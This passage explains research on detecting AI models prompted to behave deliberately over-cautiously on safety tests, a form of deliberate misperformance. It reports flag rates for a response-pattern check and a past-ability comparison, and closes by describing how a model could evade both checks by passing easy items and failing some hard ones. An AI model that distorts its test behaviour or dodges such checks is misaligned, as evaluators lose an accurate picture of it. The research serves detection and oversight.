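A strongly negative value means the responses don't fit the model's estimated ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues set the cut-off to flag 10% of 171 models that had received no such instruction. The table shows how many of the cautious runs this cut-off flagged.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged, by version of the prompt | Flagged overall |
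|---|---|---|
| Its weakest type of harm | 80 to 100% | 90% |
| When a trigger phrase appeared | 90 to 100% | 97% |
| Every item | 18 to 70% | 35% |

Each of these percentages for a single prompt version comes from only 10 or 11 runs. Uniform caution is harder to detect because a model that refuses more requests of every kind looks like an ordinary strict model.

The second check compares the model's estimated ability on a 40-item test with its past ability. Uniform caution raised the estimate by a median of 1.69, far more than selective caution did, and this check flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Together, the two checks caught 94 to 97% of runs of each kind. Their combined false-alarm rate is at least 10%, the rate for the first check alone, and is probably higher.

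The comparison with past ability works only if the model behaved normally in the past. If it has always been extra cautious during tests, its record will look consistent. A rise in ability can also be real, such as after further safety training, so the comparison is most useful for a model that its developer says hasn't changed.

The response-pattern check may work on fairly short tests. With 100 items chosen at random from the 196 and the plainest version of the prompt, it detected all 11 runs with extra caution on one type of harm, but only one of 11 uniform runs. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report no results for 25 items.

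The biggest limitation is that these models were following an instruction in a prompt, and nobody had trained them to evade detection. The prompt also told them they were being tested, so they didn't have to work it out. A model trained to hide its behaviour could learn to pass the easy items and fail some of the hard ones, and the first check would miss this. If the model did this in every test, the second check would miss it too.
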